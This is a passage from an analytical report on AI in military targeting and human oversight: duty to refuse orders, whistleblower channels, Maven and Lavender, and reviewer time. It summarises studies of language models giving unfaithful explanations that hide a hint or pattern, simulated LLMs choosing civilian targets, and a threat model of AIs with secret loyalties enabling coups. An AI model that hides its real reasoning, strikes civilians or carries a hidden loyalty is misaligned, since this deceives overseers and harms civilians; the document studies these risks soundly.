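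Now suppose she has heard that the analyst found four of 20 detections were water tankers. On that evidence, this vehicle has roughly an 80 per cent chance of being a launcher. The law sets no minimum percentage. Since 2023 the *Law of War Manual* has directed commanders to presume that people and objects are protected from attack unless the available information indicates otherwise. Lawyers could disagree about whether 80 per cent is enough, so a junior operator could hardly call the order manifestly unlawful.

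At that error rate, however, ten strikes would have an 89 per cent chance of hitting at least one tanker. A campaign can therefore be almost certain to destroy civilian vehicles even though no order in it is manifestly unlawful. The duty to refuse applies to one order at a time, so it is a poor remedy for a fault in a model. Someone has to report the fault to a person who can stop the force from using the model.

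The position changes if the operator learns something about the particular target. Suppose the live video shows villagers filling buckets from the vehicle. She reports this, and the commander replies that the program has classified it as a launcher and she must fire. He is ordering an attack on a vehicle they can both see is civilian, and she must refuse. If he replies instead that intercepted radio messages place missiles under the tank, the order's lawfulness is in doubt again, and she probably has no way to check the messages.

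Some orders are manifestly unlawful whatever the software's output. One example is an order to kill everyone a program identifies as a fighter, including those who surrender. The law forbids killing people who have surrendered, even if the program correctly identified them as fighters.

Before refusing, the operator can ask for clarification or a second look without disobeying. But she may have only minutes to ask, and the commander can still insist on the strike. A standing rule letting operators pause any strike until a second person has checked the image would probably help her more than a broader right to refuse, because she would only have to show that she had a doubt.

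### Major Pfaff's refusal

A German court has accepted a different ground for refusal, the soldier's conscience. In April 2003, soon after the invasion of Iraq, Florian Pfaff, a major in the Bundeswehr, refused to continue working on a military software project because it might support a war he considered illegal. The software was not AI, and he was not choosing targets.

Pfaff first took his concerns to a chaplain, a military doctor, parliament's commissioner for the armed forces and his superior. The superior could not rule out that the software would support Germany's participation in the war, and he declined to discuss whether the war was legal. He kept the order in force, and Pfaff refused to obey it.

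A military court demoted Pfaff to captain. He appealed, and so did the armed forces' attorney, who wanted him expelled. On 21 June 2005 the Federal Administrative Court acquitted him. Schultz explains in *Was the War on Iraq Illegal?* that the judges relied on the German constitution's guarantee that freedom of conscience is "inviolable". They looked for evidence that his decision was serious, deep and absolutely binding on him, and did not ask whether it was correct. The court stated that the order was "invalid for the soldier" (DW, *Court Backs Soldier's Anti-Iraq War Stance*, 2005). The ruling protected Pfaff but did not stop the project, and his superiors could assign the work to someone else.

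The judges also discussed the war at length and expressed "grave concerns" about its legality and about Germany's support, which included overflight rights and the protection of American bases. Schultz considers this less clear-cut than it may seem, because the court did not base its decision on a finding that the war was illegal. American military courts have avoided the question. When Lieutenant Ehren Watada refused to deploy to Iraq in 2006, the judge at his court-martial ruled that the legality of the war was not a matter for the court.

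Someone who labels images or tests a general-purpose model is in much the same position as Pfaff, because she and her superior may not know which operation will use her work. A German soldier in that job could invoke the ruling if doing the work would violate her deepest convictions. The ruling would not help a soldier whose objection is that the model has a 20 per cent false-alarm rate, because that is a technical judgement and she might be willing to work on a better model.

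The defence ministry tried to limit the ruling's reach. The Bundeswehr produced a guide to handling decisions of conscience, and Left Party legislators' questions to the government about it appear in the Bundesregierung's *Leitfaden der Bundeswehr zum Umgang mit Gewissensentscheidungen* (2006). According to *Ein Ministerium windet sich*, a critical account from the German civil liberties group Humanistische Union, the ministry argued that professional soldiers voluntarily accept an occupational risk and so have less freedom to follow their consciences.

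### The illegal-orders video

In November 2025 six Democratic members of Congress, including Senators Kelly and Slotkin, released a video reminding personnel that they must refuse illegal orders. All six were veterans of the armed forces or the intelligence services. They did not specify which orders they meant (ABC News, 2026), and President Trump accused them of sedition.

Kelly was the most exposed because he draws a military pension, and the administration holds that military law still applies to retirees. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2026), Hegseth censured him, tried to cut his retired rank and pay, and threatened him with criminal prosecution if he went on speaking. States United records that federal prosecutors also tried and failed to indict lawmakers over the video. Judge Leon temporarily blocked Hegseth's measures, and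 the government appealed.

At the appeal hearing on 7 May 2026, the government's lawyer, John Bailey, argued that judges should read the video alongside Kelly's other statements. He said they had to defer to Hegseth's finding that Kelly meant to undermine loyalty and obedience. Judge Cornelia Pillard replied that nobody in the video had told troops to disobey lawful orders, according to NTD's *Appeals Court Appears Likely to Reject Hegseth’s Claim Against Sen. Kelly*. Kelly's lawyer said Kelly had recited a bedrock principle of military law, Bloomberg Government reported. The judges seemed inclined to side with Kelly but did not rule that day, so Leon's order remained in force.

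Kelly's lawyer was right about the principle, but a short video leaves out the presumption that orders are lawful and the risk of guessing wrong. An operator who took the video as permission to refuse every doubtful target could be court-martialed. The government has a legitimate interest in preventing that misunderstanding, and it could do so by teaching troops the full rule.

The attempt to punish Kelly may also have discouraged other people from explaining the law. Forty-one former military leaders who supported Kelly's case told the district court that many veterans were staying out of public debate for fear of reprisal, but they did not measure how many.

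### Inspectors general and Congress

An analyst who finds a fault in a model can report it without refusing an order. She can go, for example, to an inspector general, an official who audits an agency and investigates complaints about it from outside the ordinary chain of command. The Pentagon and each military department have one. The military whistleblower statute (10 U.S.C. § 1034) forbids anyone to restrict a service member's lawful communications with an inspector general or a member of Congress, or to punish her for them.

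This protection covers even a letter in which the analyst tells her senator that the armed forces should not use AI for targeting at all, provided she includes nothing classified. The statute also protects reports to certain other officials, including her chain of command, but only if she reasonably believes they disclose wrongdoing such as a violation of law, gross mismanagement or a substantial and specific danger to public safety. An error rate of 20 per cent may not qualify by itself. Her case would be stronger if she could show that the programme office knew the rate but told commanders it was 5 per cent.

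To win a reprisal case, an officer has to show a link between her report and what happened to her career. *Protecting Military Whistleblowers* (Congressional Research Service, 2020) lists four questions that investigators ask: whether she made or prepared a protected communication, whether someone took or threatened an unfavourable personnel action, whether that person knew about the communication, and whether it influenced the decision. The last question is hard to answer when the harm is an ordinary performance report. A senior rater who leaves her out of the top category can say, perhaps truthfully, that other officers were better.

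Inspectors general also investigate slowly. The statute requires them to notify the complainant and Congress if a reprisal case takes longer than 180 days. A promotion board may have passed her over by then. Courts have held that the statute gives her no right to sue the superior who punished her. A senator can ask questions on her behalf but cannot order the Pentagon to correct a model or promote an officer.

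### The 2025 changes to inspector general procedure

On 30 September 2025 Hegseth told senior officers that the inspector general process had been "weaponized", putting "complainers, ideologues and poor performers in the driver's seat". The same day he ordered changes to it. Reuters' *'Assault on oversight'* (2025) reports that some current and former officials partly agreed with his criticism. A false accusation can stall an officer's career for months, and his memo generally allows promotions and assignments to continue during an investigation.

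The memo also requires a "credibility assessment" within seven duty days of a complaint and bars most complaints about events more than a year old unless there is "new compelling evidence". Investigators must send updates every 14 days to the complainant, the person under investigation and that person's commander. The military departments must identify people who file several complaints that are frivolous, knowingly false or without credible evidence. They must also explore using AI, with human oversight, to meet the seven-day deadline, according to Nextgov's *Hegseth, Vought actions heighten fears about continued inspector general independence* (2025). Faith Williams of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, told Nextgov the assessment and updates could be useful, but the attention to repeat complainants seemed to assume bad faith.

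Two senior Democrats, Robert Garcia and Adam Smith, objected to much of the memo in a letter released by House Oversight Democrats (2025). They warned that telling a suspect about an investigation's next steps could lead to retaliation, witness tampering and the destruction of evidence. They noted that the memo did not define "frivolous" but mentioned prosecution for false statements in its discussion of repeat complainants. They believed a companion memo on discrimination complaints showed that Hegseth intended to end anonymous reporting. They asked him how far the changes applied to the inspectors general of the individual services, which suggests that the memo's scope was unclear.

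These rules work badly for complaints about software. To assess the tanker problem, an investigator would need the model's test results and a random sample of its detections, which a contractor may not hand over within seven days. If the programme office releases a new version every month and each one still mistakes tankers for launchers, the analyst will have a new fault to report each time, and someone who does not understand the software may take her for a serial complainer. The one-year limit could also exclude an error found only in a late investigation of a strike.

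The Pentagon's inspector general still investigates reprisals. In December 2025 the office announced a report on a reprisal investigation at the Army War College (DoD OIG, *Press Releases*). The Senate confirmed a new inspector general, Platte Moring, the same month (Department of War Office of Inspector General, 2026). But President Trump had dismissed at least 17 inspectors general across the government by October 2025, according to Reuters, so a complainant has some reason to doubt how independent their successors will be.

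### Complaints about classified systems

An analyst cannot simply send a model's classified error rate to her senator's office. The Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection Act of 1998 gave civilian employees and contractors of the intelligence agencies a secure way to take complaints to Congress. *Intelligence Community Whistleblower Provisions* (DeVine, 2024) describes the process in detail. The complaint must raise an "urgent concern", such as a serious problem, a violation of law or a deficiency in an intelligence activity.

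The employee takes the complaint to the agency's inspector general, who has 14 days to decide whether it is credible and, if so, send it to the agency head. The agency head then has seven days to forward it to the congressional intelligence committees. If the inspector general rejects the complaint or reports it inaccurately, the employee may contact the committees directly, but must first notify the agency head and follow the head's instructions on protecting secrets. No court can review how the agency handles the complaint.

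In 2019 the acting director of national intelligence initially withheld a complaint about President Trump's dealings with Ukraine, although the inspector general had found it credible and urgent. Congress later gave inspectors general sole authority to decide what counts as an urgent concern.

The act does not cover disagreements about public policy, so a civilian analyst at an intelligence agency could report that managers had hidden a model's failures, but not that the government is wrong to let AI propose targets. She might also have to show that the problem lies in an intelligence activity and not in the military operation that uses its results. The act does not cover service members assigned to the same agency, but Section 1034 protects them against reprisal, and they can take classified complaints to the Pentagon's inspector general. ODNI, the office that coordinates American intelligence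 agencies, warns that giving secrets to someone without a clearance and a need to know may be an unauthorised disclosure, so a journalist is never a lawful recipient, however serious the fault.

A separate statute protects whistleblowers who work for defence contractors, and Congress strengthened protection for intelligence contractors in 2018. These protections matter because a contractor's engineer may be the only person who has seen both the test results and the complaints from the field. But the company may have told her that its test results are trade secrets, and she may need a lawyer to find out whether she can disclose them to an inspector general.

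### Germany's Parliamentary Commissioner for the Armed Forces

In Germany the Bundestag, the national parliament, elects a Parliamentary Commissioner for the Armed Forces for a five-year term. Under the constitution, the commissioner protects soldiers' basic rights and helps parliament oversee the military. Any soldier may write directly to the commissioner without telling a superior, and the law forbids the armed forces from punishing soldiers for doing so. The commissioner can demand information and documents from the defence ministry, visit units without notice, and describe problems in a published annual report.

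An American inspector general belongs to the department he investigates, whereas Germany's parliamentary commissioner for the armed forces answers to parliament. A German soldier therefore does not have to trust the defence minister to respect the independence of the person who reads her complaint. The commissioner can also notice when soldiers in different units independently report the same fault, and ask the ministry to explain it.

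The commissioner cannot cancel an order, withdraw a system or overturn a promotion decision. Pfaff's superior kept the order in force even though Pfaff had approached the office. The commissioner does not process anonymous complaints, and the minister can withhold information for compelling reasons of secrecy. The office works mainly on soldiers' rights and conditions of service, so it would need technical help to judge whether a model's test results were sound.

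### Hugh Thompson and the drone that might replace him

All these safeguards assume that a person is there to notice that something is wrong. At My Lai that person was Hugh Thompson, a US Army helicopter pilot who saw soldiers killing civilians and landed several times to help the villagers. He confronted Calley, who outranked him, and told his own crew to shoot the American soldiers if they fired on him or the people he was rescuing. American troops killed between 175 and 500 people in the village. Probasco and Jang (2025) point out in *Military AI* that the toll would have been higher without Thompson's crew.

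Thompson could see the victims, did not serve under Calley, and had a radio and an armed crew. Probasco and Jang suggest that on a future battlefield, a drone might be overhead in his place. They imagine a "Thompson drone" that recognises unarmed civilians and intervenes, and they distinguish three roles for it according to how much freedom it has to weigh one goal against another and how easily people can ignore it.

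As a tool, the drone would only send pictures or relay messages. As a coach, it would tell Calley that he was attacking civilians and recommend that he stop, but he could ignore it. He would face more pressure if it also reported his refusal to headquarters. As an enforcer, it would threaten to shoot, as Thompson did, and leave the soldiers no real choice. Probasco and Jang do not recommend an enforcer, but they want commanders to consider how much of their troops' independent judgement they are willing to give up for a better chance of preventing a massacre.

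Errors matter much more if a drone uses force than if it only sends warnings. To use invented numbers, suppose that one assault in 10,000 is a massacre, and that the drone detects 90 per cent of massacres but wrongly intervenes in 1 per cent of lawful assaults. In 10,000 assaults it would probably stop the one massacre and would intervene wrongly about 100 times. If it only sent warnings, those false alarms might be well worth accepting. If it fired on American troops, it would wrongly endanger them about 100 times, often while the enemy was also shooting at them.

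A drone that only warns has the opposite weakness, because a commander bent on killing civilians can switch it off or shoot it down. Disabling it would be less effective if it reported to a headquarters outside his control, since people there would at least see that the signal had stopped. But they might still fail to act, or try to hide what happened, as the Army did after the My Lai massacre.

### When nobody is left to refuse

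Automation may also remove the people who could refuse orders. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) examine how a small group could use AI to seize power. In a summary of the paper, they observe that even dictators have needed soldiers, officials and workers, and that this dependence spreads power through society. If machines loyal to one person could do those jobs, that person would no longer need anyone's cooperation. Davidson and colleagues consider the military the most worrying case because autonomous weapons could replace the soldiers a coup would otherwise need.

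The attempted coup by Soviet hardliners in August 1991 supports this argument. Officers of the elite Alpha unit declined to storm the Russian parliament building in Moscow, and the coup collapsed within days. Machines programmed to follow orders might have carried out the assault.

A smaller staff can weaken this check long before an army is fully automated. Suppose an illegal strike requires 20 people to cooperate and each has an independent 5 per cent chance of refusing. The chance of at least one refusal is 64 per cent. If software takes over 18 of the jobs, that chance falls to about 10 per cent. These figures are only illustrative, because real people influence one another. A single refusal also may not stop anything. At My Lai, some soldiers refused to shoot while others went on killing. Someone who fails to stop a crime can still report it later, but automation also reduces the number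 of witnesses.

Davidson and colleagues identify two further dangers. Someone with access to an AI's development might give it a secret loyalty that others cannot detect, so that it behaves properly until the person it secretly serves needs it. A few people might also have exclusive access to AI that is good at planning, persuasion or hacking. In either case, a general could wrongly believe that he commanded a loyal force.

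Current systems do not make a coup of this kind possible, because armed forces still need people to maintain aircraft, load weapons and guard bases. The argument therefore concerns forces much more automated than today's. Davidson and colleagues expect militaries to be cautious about full autonomy, but warn that competition could push them to adopt it before they have adequate safeguards.

### AI that refuses illegal orders

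One response is to design AI systems that can refuse orders. Forethought's *AI-enabled coups* recommends that developers require AI systems to follow the law and refuse to assist coups. It suggests putting these rules in government contracts and in the documents that describe a model's intended behaviour. *Law-Following AI* (2025), by Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues, argues more broadly that designers should make AI agents refuse seriously illegal instructions, even from their principals. In 2009, the roboticist Ronald Arkin proposed an "ethical governor" for weapons, a component that would block attacks that broke rules derived from the law of war.

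Such a system would have some advantages over a frightened junior soldier. It has no career to protect, and it could apply the same rule consistently without getting tired. A designer could also test it on thousands of simulated orders before deployment, which is impossible with a human conscience. But it would depend on the information it received. Arkin's governor could not save the people around the water tanker if the image-recognition model had already misidentified the vehicle as a launcher.

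The main objection is that a machine refusing an elected government's lawful order would override the voters, just as a disobedient officer would. The company that trained it, or the engineers who wrote its rules, might in effect decide which operations the country could carry out. Limits that suppliers place on military use of their models raise a related problem. The law is also often uncertain, and a machine would have to choose an interpretation before any judge had ruled. In the Pfaff case, a court with months to deliberate expressed grave concerns about the Iraq war, while the American and British governments maintained that it was lawful.

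A democracy can tolerate human refusal more easily than refusal by an AI because human refusal is usually limited. Pfaff's refusal took one officer off one project, and judges then examined his reasons. If every drone in a fleet ran the same model, a mistaken refusal could stop all of them at once, perhaps during an invasion. An enemy who learned what triggered the refusals could trigger them deliberately, for example by making military vehicles look like ambulances.

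Obedience can also be undemocratic. A president who orders the army to close the legislature is attacking the institutions that gave him his authority, and a machine that refuses him is protecting them. The objection is therefore strongest against machines that refuse doubtful orders and much weaker against those that refuse only manifestly unlawful ones, which a human soldier would also have to refuse. When an order is doubtful, the machine could ask for confirmation, record the concern and alert a lawyer or a second commander. The legislature could define the few cases in which the machine must refuse outright, so that a supplier would not make that decision.

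This arrangement would work better against a rogue lieutenant than against a head of government. The lieutenant could not retrain the model, but a leader who controlled the ministry and its contractors could tell engineers to remove the restriction before giving the illegal order. Preventing that would require people outside the leader's control who could inspect the model and detect the change, and some engineers who were willing to refuse.

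## How opaque outputs affect the people who must check them

Even people who are free to object need grounds for objecting. An analyst who disagrees with a colleague about a drone image can ask what he saw in it and judge his reasons. If a machine-learning model has marked a water tanker as a missile launcher, she gets only a box around the vehicle and a label. The model is opaque, meaning that it is difficult to know why it gave a particular output, so she has to judge the label without the reasoning behind it.

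### Why a trained network gives no reasons

An image-recognition network receives a drone picture as a grid of numbers for brightness and colour. It multiplies these by other numbers, called weights, adds up the products, and repeats the process through many layers to produce a score for each label, such as 0.87 for "launcher". A training procedure sets the weights, not an engineer. Engineers supply thousands of pictures that people have labelled, and the procedure repeatedly adjusts every weight to reduce the network's errors.

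The trained network may have millions of weights, and none of them is a rule such as "launchers have tubes". An engineer could print them all and redo every calculation without learning whether the network had responded to the tubes, the length of the vehicle, or the bare ground that happened to be under most launchers in the training pictures.

In 2016 Jenna Burrell, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, distinguished three sources of opacity: deliberate concealment, lack of expertise and complexity. In *Building Trust in Military AI Starts with Opening the Black Box*, Lindelauf and Meerveld (2025) write that companies often conceal their methods because they fear losing a competitive advantage. The two, who work on data science for the Dutch defence ministry, suggest contracts that would let trusted government partners audit a system while it stays closed to the rest of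 the market.

Governments also conceal from suppliers how they use their tools. Anthropic officials learned only after the January 2026 raid on Venezuela that planners had used the company's tools for it, according to Defense One's *The real danger of military AI isn’t killer robots*. One official said the main worry was that the company had not validated its model for compiling target lists. The law professor Ashley Deeks calls opaque AI inside secret institutions a "double black box".

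Training can reduce the lack of expertise, but few people are available to provide it. A former senior official told Defense One that AI companies probably had only one or two people on site to help military users, if any.

An opaque system would still be hard to understand even if the supplier disclosed everything to an expert reviewer. Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, point out that a network has too many connections for anyone to examine, and that engineers may retrain it within weeks, before reviewers finish a full review of the old version. They add that it may be impossible, even in principle, to say what some of the learned parts mean. Researchers can now identify what certain components respond to, but this work does not yet give an operator a reason she can check in the minutes before a strike.

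### From sensor data to an approved target

In *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, pieces together how the system handles a target. It reports that US Central Command's version drew on 179 data sources in 2024. Models find possible targets in video and satellite images and put yellow boxes around them. A user can select one, compare the aircraft or artillery that could hit it, order the strike and watch the result, all in the same program.

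The table shows one target at each of these steps. Its last column is inferred from how such software works, because the actual screens are classified.

| Step | What the software does | What the reviewer sees | What the reviewer may not see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collection | Combines video, radar, intercepts and reports | Objects on a map | The age and reliability of each source |
| Detection | Scores objects and boxes the high-scoring ones | A box and a label | What raised the score, and which objects narrowly missed the threshold |
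| Interpretation | Summarises reports and finds patterns across detections | A few paragraphs of fluent text | Reports that the summary omits |
| Pairing | Ranks weapons by time to strike, distance and fuel | A list of options | How much each factor counted |
| Approval | Transmits the order | The proposed strike | Whether earlier reviewers made their own checks |

People still take part throughout. *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, stresses that algorithms do not turn raw data into a finished, approved target. But people now do less of the work. Katrina Manson, a reporter who wrote a book on Project Maven, told Hendrix (2026), in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, that she had found six points in the decision process where people had been involved. She said that with Maven, computers were replacing them at three of these, and at one a person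 was becoming a supervisor. Her reporting on this dates from 2023 and 2024, so the division of labour may have changed again.

Small design choices affect what a reviewer can notice. Special forces first tried Maven's algorithms in Somalia. The software assessed each video frame separately, so its markings flickered on and off, and analysts soon stopped using it. The team also had to choose whether the markings would be outlines or solid blobs, since a blob could hide a weapon on someone's shoulder.

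Apparent agreement between sources can also mislead reviewers. Suppose an image-detection model mistakes a tanker for a launcher and draws a box around it. An intelligence officer sees the box and reports a "suspected launcher", and a language model then cites that report in its summary. The reviewer sees an image and a report that agree, although both depend on the same mistaken detection. She would have to trace the report back to its origin to discover this, and the summary was supposed to save her that work.

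### What explanation tools can show

Engineers have built tools that try to recover the reasons for an output. Some shade the parts of an image that most affected the score. Others hide or alter parts of it and record how the score changes. If the shading falls on the road instead of the vehicle, the analyst has good reason to doubt the result.

An experiment published in 2016 by Marco Tulio Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin shows the benefit of explaining a classifier's outputs. They deliberately trained a poor classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. At first, 10 of 27 students with some machine-learning education trusted it. After the students saw which parts of the pictures had affected its classifications, only three did.

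The tools are less useful when the explanation looks sensible. If the shading covers the long cylinder on the back of the truck, the analyst may feel reassured, but tankers and launchers both carry long cylinders. The shading also may not reflect what the network learned. In 2018 Julius Adebayo and colleagues replaced the trained weights of image networks with random numbers, erasing what the networks had learned. Some popular tools still produced much the same shading, apparently because they were mostly tracing the edges of objects.

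A language model can write out reasons for its answer, but it generates them the same way it generates any other text, and they may omit what actually determined the answer. In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models sample questions whose correct answer was always option A. The models then tended to choose A on new questions and justified the choice without mentioning the pattern. In 2025, Anthropic researchers found that when a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, used a hint, it mentioned the hint only about a quarter of the time. Companies have since replaced the models in both experiments, but the findings show why a reviewer should not treat a convincing explanation as a record of how the software reached its answer.

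Explanations may also be worst when reviewers most need them. Lindelauf and Meerveld note that object-detection models often become less explainable when the data differ from their training data. A model trained on desert pictures may make more mistakes in a snowy forest and give poorer explanations of them. The analyst would learn more about whether the vehicle is a launcher from an independent check, such as a radar image the model did not use, than from the explanation.

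### West Point cadets and the public

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output despite contrary evidence. The opposite mistake, algorithm aversion, is rejecting good advice because it comes from a machine. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the result.

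Kahn and colleagues tested both tendencies on 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 people from nine countries who had done the same task in 2022, all aged 25 or under and with some university education. Participants used an aircraft's wings and tail to decide whether it was friendly or hostile. After five practice rounds they did ten more, with seven or ten seconds for each. In most rounds, after their first answer, they received a suggestion from either an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The experimenters described each adviser as either extensively tested or still in testing, and randomly varied whether the advice was right.

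In the five easier rounds, participants could check the advice against the picture. Cadets followed the AI to a wrong answer in 3.9 per cent of these rounds (20 of 516) and the public in 9.0 per cent (143 of 1,592). These totals include rounds in which the AI was right. In rounds with wrong advice, the estimates were 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for the public, after adjusting for age, skill at the task and other factors. Cadets switched answers almost twice as often when they heard that the adviser had been extensively tested, but this made hardly any difference to the public.

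Cadets and the public rejected correct AI advice at nearly the same rate, 44.4 and 45.1 per cent respectively. These figures probably exaggerate algorithm aversion. Kahn and colleagues describe the analysis as covering rounds in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer. But 236 cadets doing five easy rounds each, with a four-in-nine chance of AI advice per round, would receive advice in about 524 rounds, close to the 516 in the analysis. The analysis therefore seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the cadet. A cadet who was right from the start and kept her answer would then count as having rejected good advice.

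The result for automation bias is encouraging, but it does not show that military training caused the difference. The cadets scored 77 per cent during practice against the public's 52 per cent, and they knew more about AI. The adjusted analysis accounted for both differences, but the groups also differed in other ways, including nationality and the year they were tested. The experiment also could not measure errors of omission, in which a person misses a danger because the software raised no alarm.

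Conditions on a targeting staff are harder in one respect than in the experiment, where the AI was wrong about half the time, which might put anyone on guard. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review that found more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate software than with software whose accuracy varies. The Army War College's journal carried a similar warning that people stop paying attention when AI seldom fails. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, Kraus's (2026) review of Manson's book, quotes one American officer describing his own work with Maven as "Accept. Accept. Accept." Research that Kahn and colleagues cite suggests requiring users to verify results independently. Explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust.

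### Advice from language models

Whether an aircraft is friendly is a single question with a correct answer. A language model may instead summarise 50 reports or recommend how to respond to an enemy advance, and nobody can check such output against a picture in ten seconds. Wharton researchers found in a January 2026 study, reported by Defense One, that people using language models spent less and less time scrutinising the results. Some relied on an answer even when they knew it was wrong, which the researchers called "cognitive surrender". A Princeton study the next month found that a popular chatbot's agreeable manner made users more confident without bringing them closer to the truth. Neither study tested officers planning strikes, but a staff that already favours one plan could easily check a model's answer too little and become too confident in it.

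The choice of model also affects which options people get to review. Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, ran 90 simulated crises in which language models acted for states in conflict. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1 all selected civilian objects as targets, contrary to the law of war, with breach rates from 16.7 to 66.7 per cent. Llama averaged 3.47 strikes on civilian targets per simulation and Gemini 0.90. The models also accepted more harm as the crises went on, and the average simulated civilian casualty value of their actions rose from 16.5 in early turns to 27.7 in late ones.

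These were older, off-the-shelf models, and no human reviewed their choices, so the rates do not predict how a current military system would behave. The differences between models matter more for a reviewer, because an officer who receives three options from one model cannot tell whether another would have proposed a less harmful fourth. Staff could run the same question through two models and compare the answers, although models trained on similar data may have the same blind spots.

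### Maven's accuracy, then and now

The published accuracy figures for Maven come from its early years. Kraus writes that more than half of the detections were wrong when special forces began using its algorithms in Somalia. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) reports that in other early tests the system correctly identified tanks 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts, and only 30 per cent of the time in snow. Image recognition has improved greatly since then, so these figures do not show how accurate the version that US forces used in Iran was. No comparable official figure for that version appears to be public.

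Later disclosures mostly concern procedures and speed, and those cited here don't show how often the targets were wrong. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which supplies Maven's imagery models, has set formal evaluation criteria and introduced a standard "model card", a short description of a model and its performance. MeriTalk's *NGA Expands Maven AI System in Year of AI, Whitworth Says* reported that the agency had accredited two models. The agency's director said that one targeting cell had cut the time from detection to strike from hours to minutes in an exercise, according to Breaking Defense (2025). CSIS reports that in another series of exercises, about 20 people using Maven matched a cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had more than 2,000 staff.

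A high accuracy figure can mislead a reviewer when real targets are rare. Suppose a drone films 1,000 vehicles, of which ten are launchers. A model finds nine of the ten and wrongly marks 2 per cent of the other 990 as launchers. It has classified about 98 per cent of the vehicles correctly, but more than two-thirds of the roughly 29 detections the reviewer sees are wrong. She needs to know what share of detections is correct in her own area, which the overall accuracy score does not measure.

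A correct detection can also lead to a wrong decision to strike. During the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. According to Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*, the algorithm correctly detected the vehicle but could not identify the men inside, who were farm labourers on their way home from an olive press. Two died, and a third, Barakat, lost an arm. The US military rejected Barakat's claim that it had harmed civilians, and it never released the results of a second review.

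Shabibi also examined Maven's introduction in Somalia and found that civilian harm rose, with no evidence that the software had reduced it. The number of strikes that used Maven remains classified, so it is unclear whether the software caused the rise. The finding still casts doubt on confident claims that early military AI made targeting safer.

### The dispute over Lavender

Israel's Lavender system raised the same concern about human review on a much larger scale. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported on it in *+972 Magazine*, drawing on interviews with six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. They said it rated how likely people in Gaza were to belong to an armed group and marked as many as 37,000 as suspects. Officers reportedly treated its output like a human decision and often checked only that the target was male. One said he spent about 20 seconds on each target.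 Staff reportedly kept using the system knowing that it was wrong in about 10 per cent of cases.

The Israeli army denied using AI to identify terrorist operatives. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said it was not a list of people whom troops could attack. The army said its rules required analysts to examine each target independently and confirm that an attack would comply with international law. Kahn and colleagues, citing later Washington Post reporting, think the early claim that operators had only seconds was probably incorrect. In their view, the use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels that Israeli commanders had chosen to accept.

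These accounts conflict, perhaps partly because some describe the rules and others describe what particular units did. Records of how long reviews took would help settle the matter, but the army has not published them. If the 10 per cent figure was right, a list of 37,000 would contain about 3,700 mistakes before any review. Catching them would be harder than recognising a tanker, because membership of an armed group does not show in a photograph. An analyst would have to examine a person's messages, movements and contacts. Checking that the target is a man would remove very few of the errors.

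If Kahn and colleagues are right, more disciplined reviewers would solve only part of the problem, because commanders who accept lower-confidence outputs send more wrong names to the same analysts.

### How much time a reviewer has

Maven helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, ten times what was possible before, according to CSIS. An Airwars analysis in Newswav's *‘We want to use it for everything’* found that the United States and Israel reported hitting more targets in the first 100 hours than the American-led coalition against Islamic State did in its first six months. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that witnesses at a congressional hearing in September 2026 warned that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions made at this speed.

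A single team reviewing 1,000 targets in 24 hours would have about 86 seconds per target. Twenty teams working in parallel around the clock would have about 29 minutes per target. If the teams alternated in 12-hour shifts, only ten would be on duty at once, and the time per target would fall to about 14 minutes.

These are averages for an imagined staff, and they do not show how long anyone spent on a target in Iran. Military planners usually prepare many of the targets for the first day of a war weeks or months ahead, and could have reviewed them then. But a file prepared that early may no longer match the building, as reportedly happened with the school in Minab. Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026) noted that it was unclear how the campaign used Maven, and how much. Manson told Hendrix that judging whether commanders vet targets properly would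 require the military to disclose how long each decision takes and how many sources support it.

Review time affects how many errors reviewers catch. The next table uses invented rates to show how many wrong targets would pass review if software recommended 1,000 targets.

| Wrong recommendations | Reviewers catch 90% | Reviewers catch 60% | Reviewers catch 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% (50 targets) | 5 pass | 20 pass | 35 pass |
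| 10% (100 targets) | 10 pass | 40 pass | 70 pass |
| 20% (200 targets) | 20 pass | 80 pass | 140 pass |

A more accurate model can lead to more mistaken strikes if reviewers come to rely on it and miss more of its errors. Suppose an update halves the error rate from 10 to 5 per cent, but the share of errors that reviewers catch falls from 80 to 50 per cent. Of every 1,000 recommendations, reviewers would then approve 25 wrong targets, up from 20 before the update.

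Volume can have a similar effect. If a staff checks 100 targets a day, 10 per cent of them are wrong and the staff catches 80 per cent of the errors, two wrong targets get through. If AI raises the number to 1,000 and halves the error rate, ten get through at the same catch rate. The total over a whole war may still be lower if the faster campaign hits the same list and ends sooner, but it will be higher if commanders use the extra capacity to extend the list. A former senior official told Defense One that pressure to find more targets grows in every conflict, especially once forces have worked through the first list.

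A second reviewer would help only if she worked independently of the first. If each caught 80 per cent of wrong targets and their mistakes were unrelated, 4 per cent would get past both. If both looked at the same box and read the same summary, the second might miss nearly everything the first had missed.

### The fallibility of human targeting

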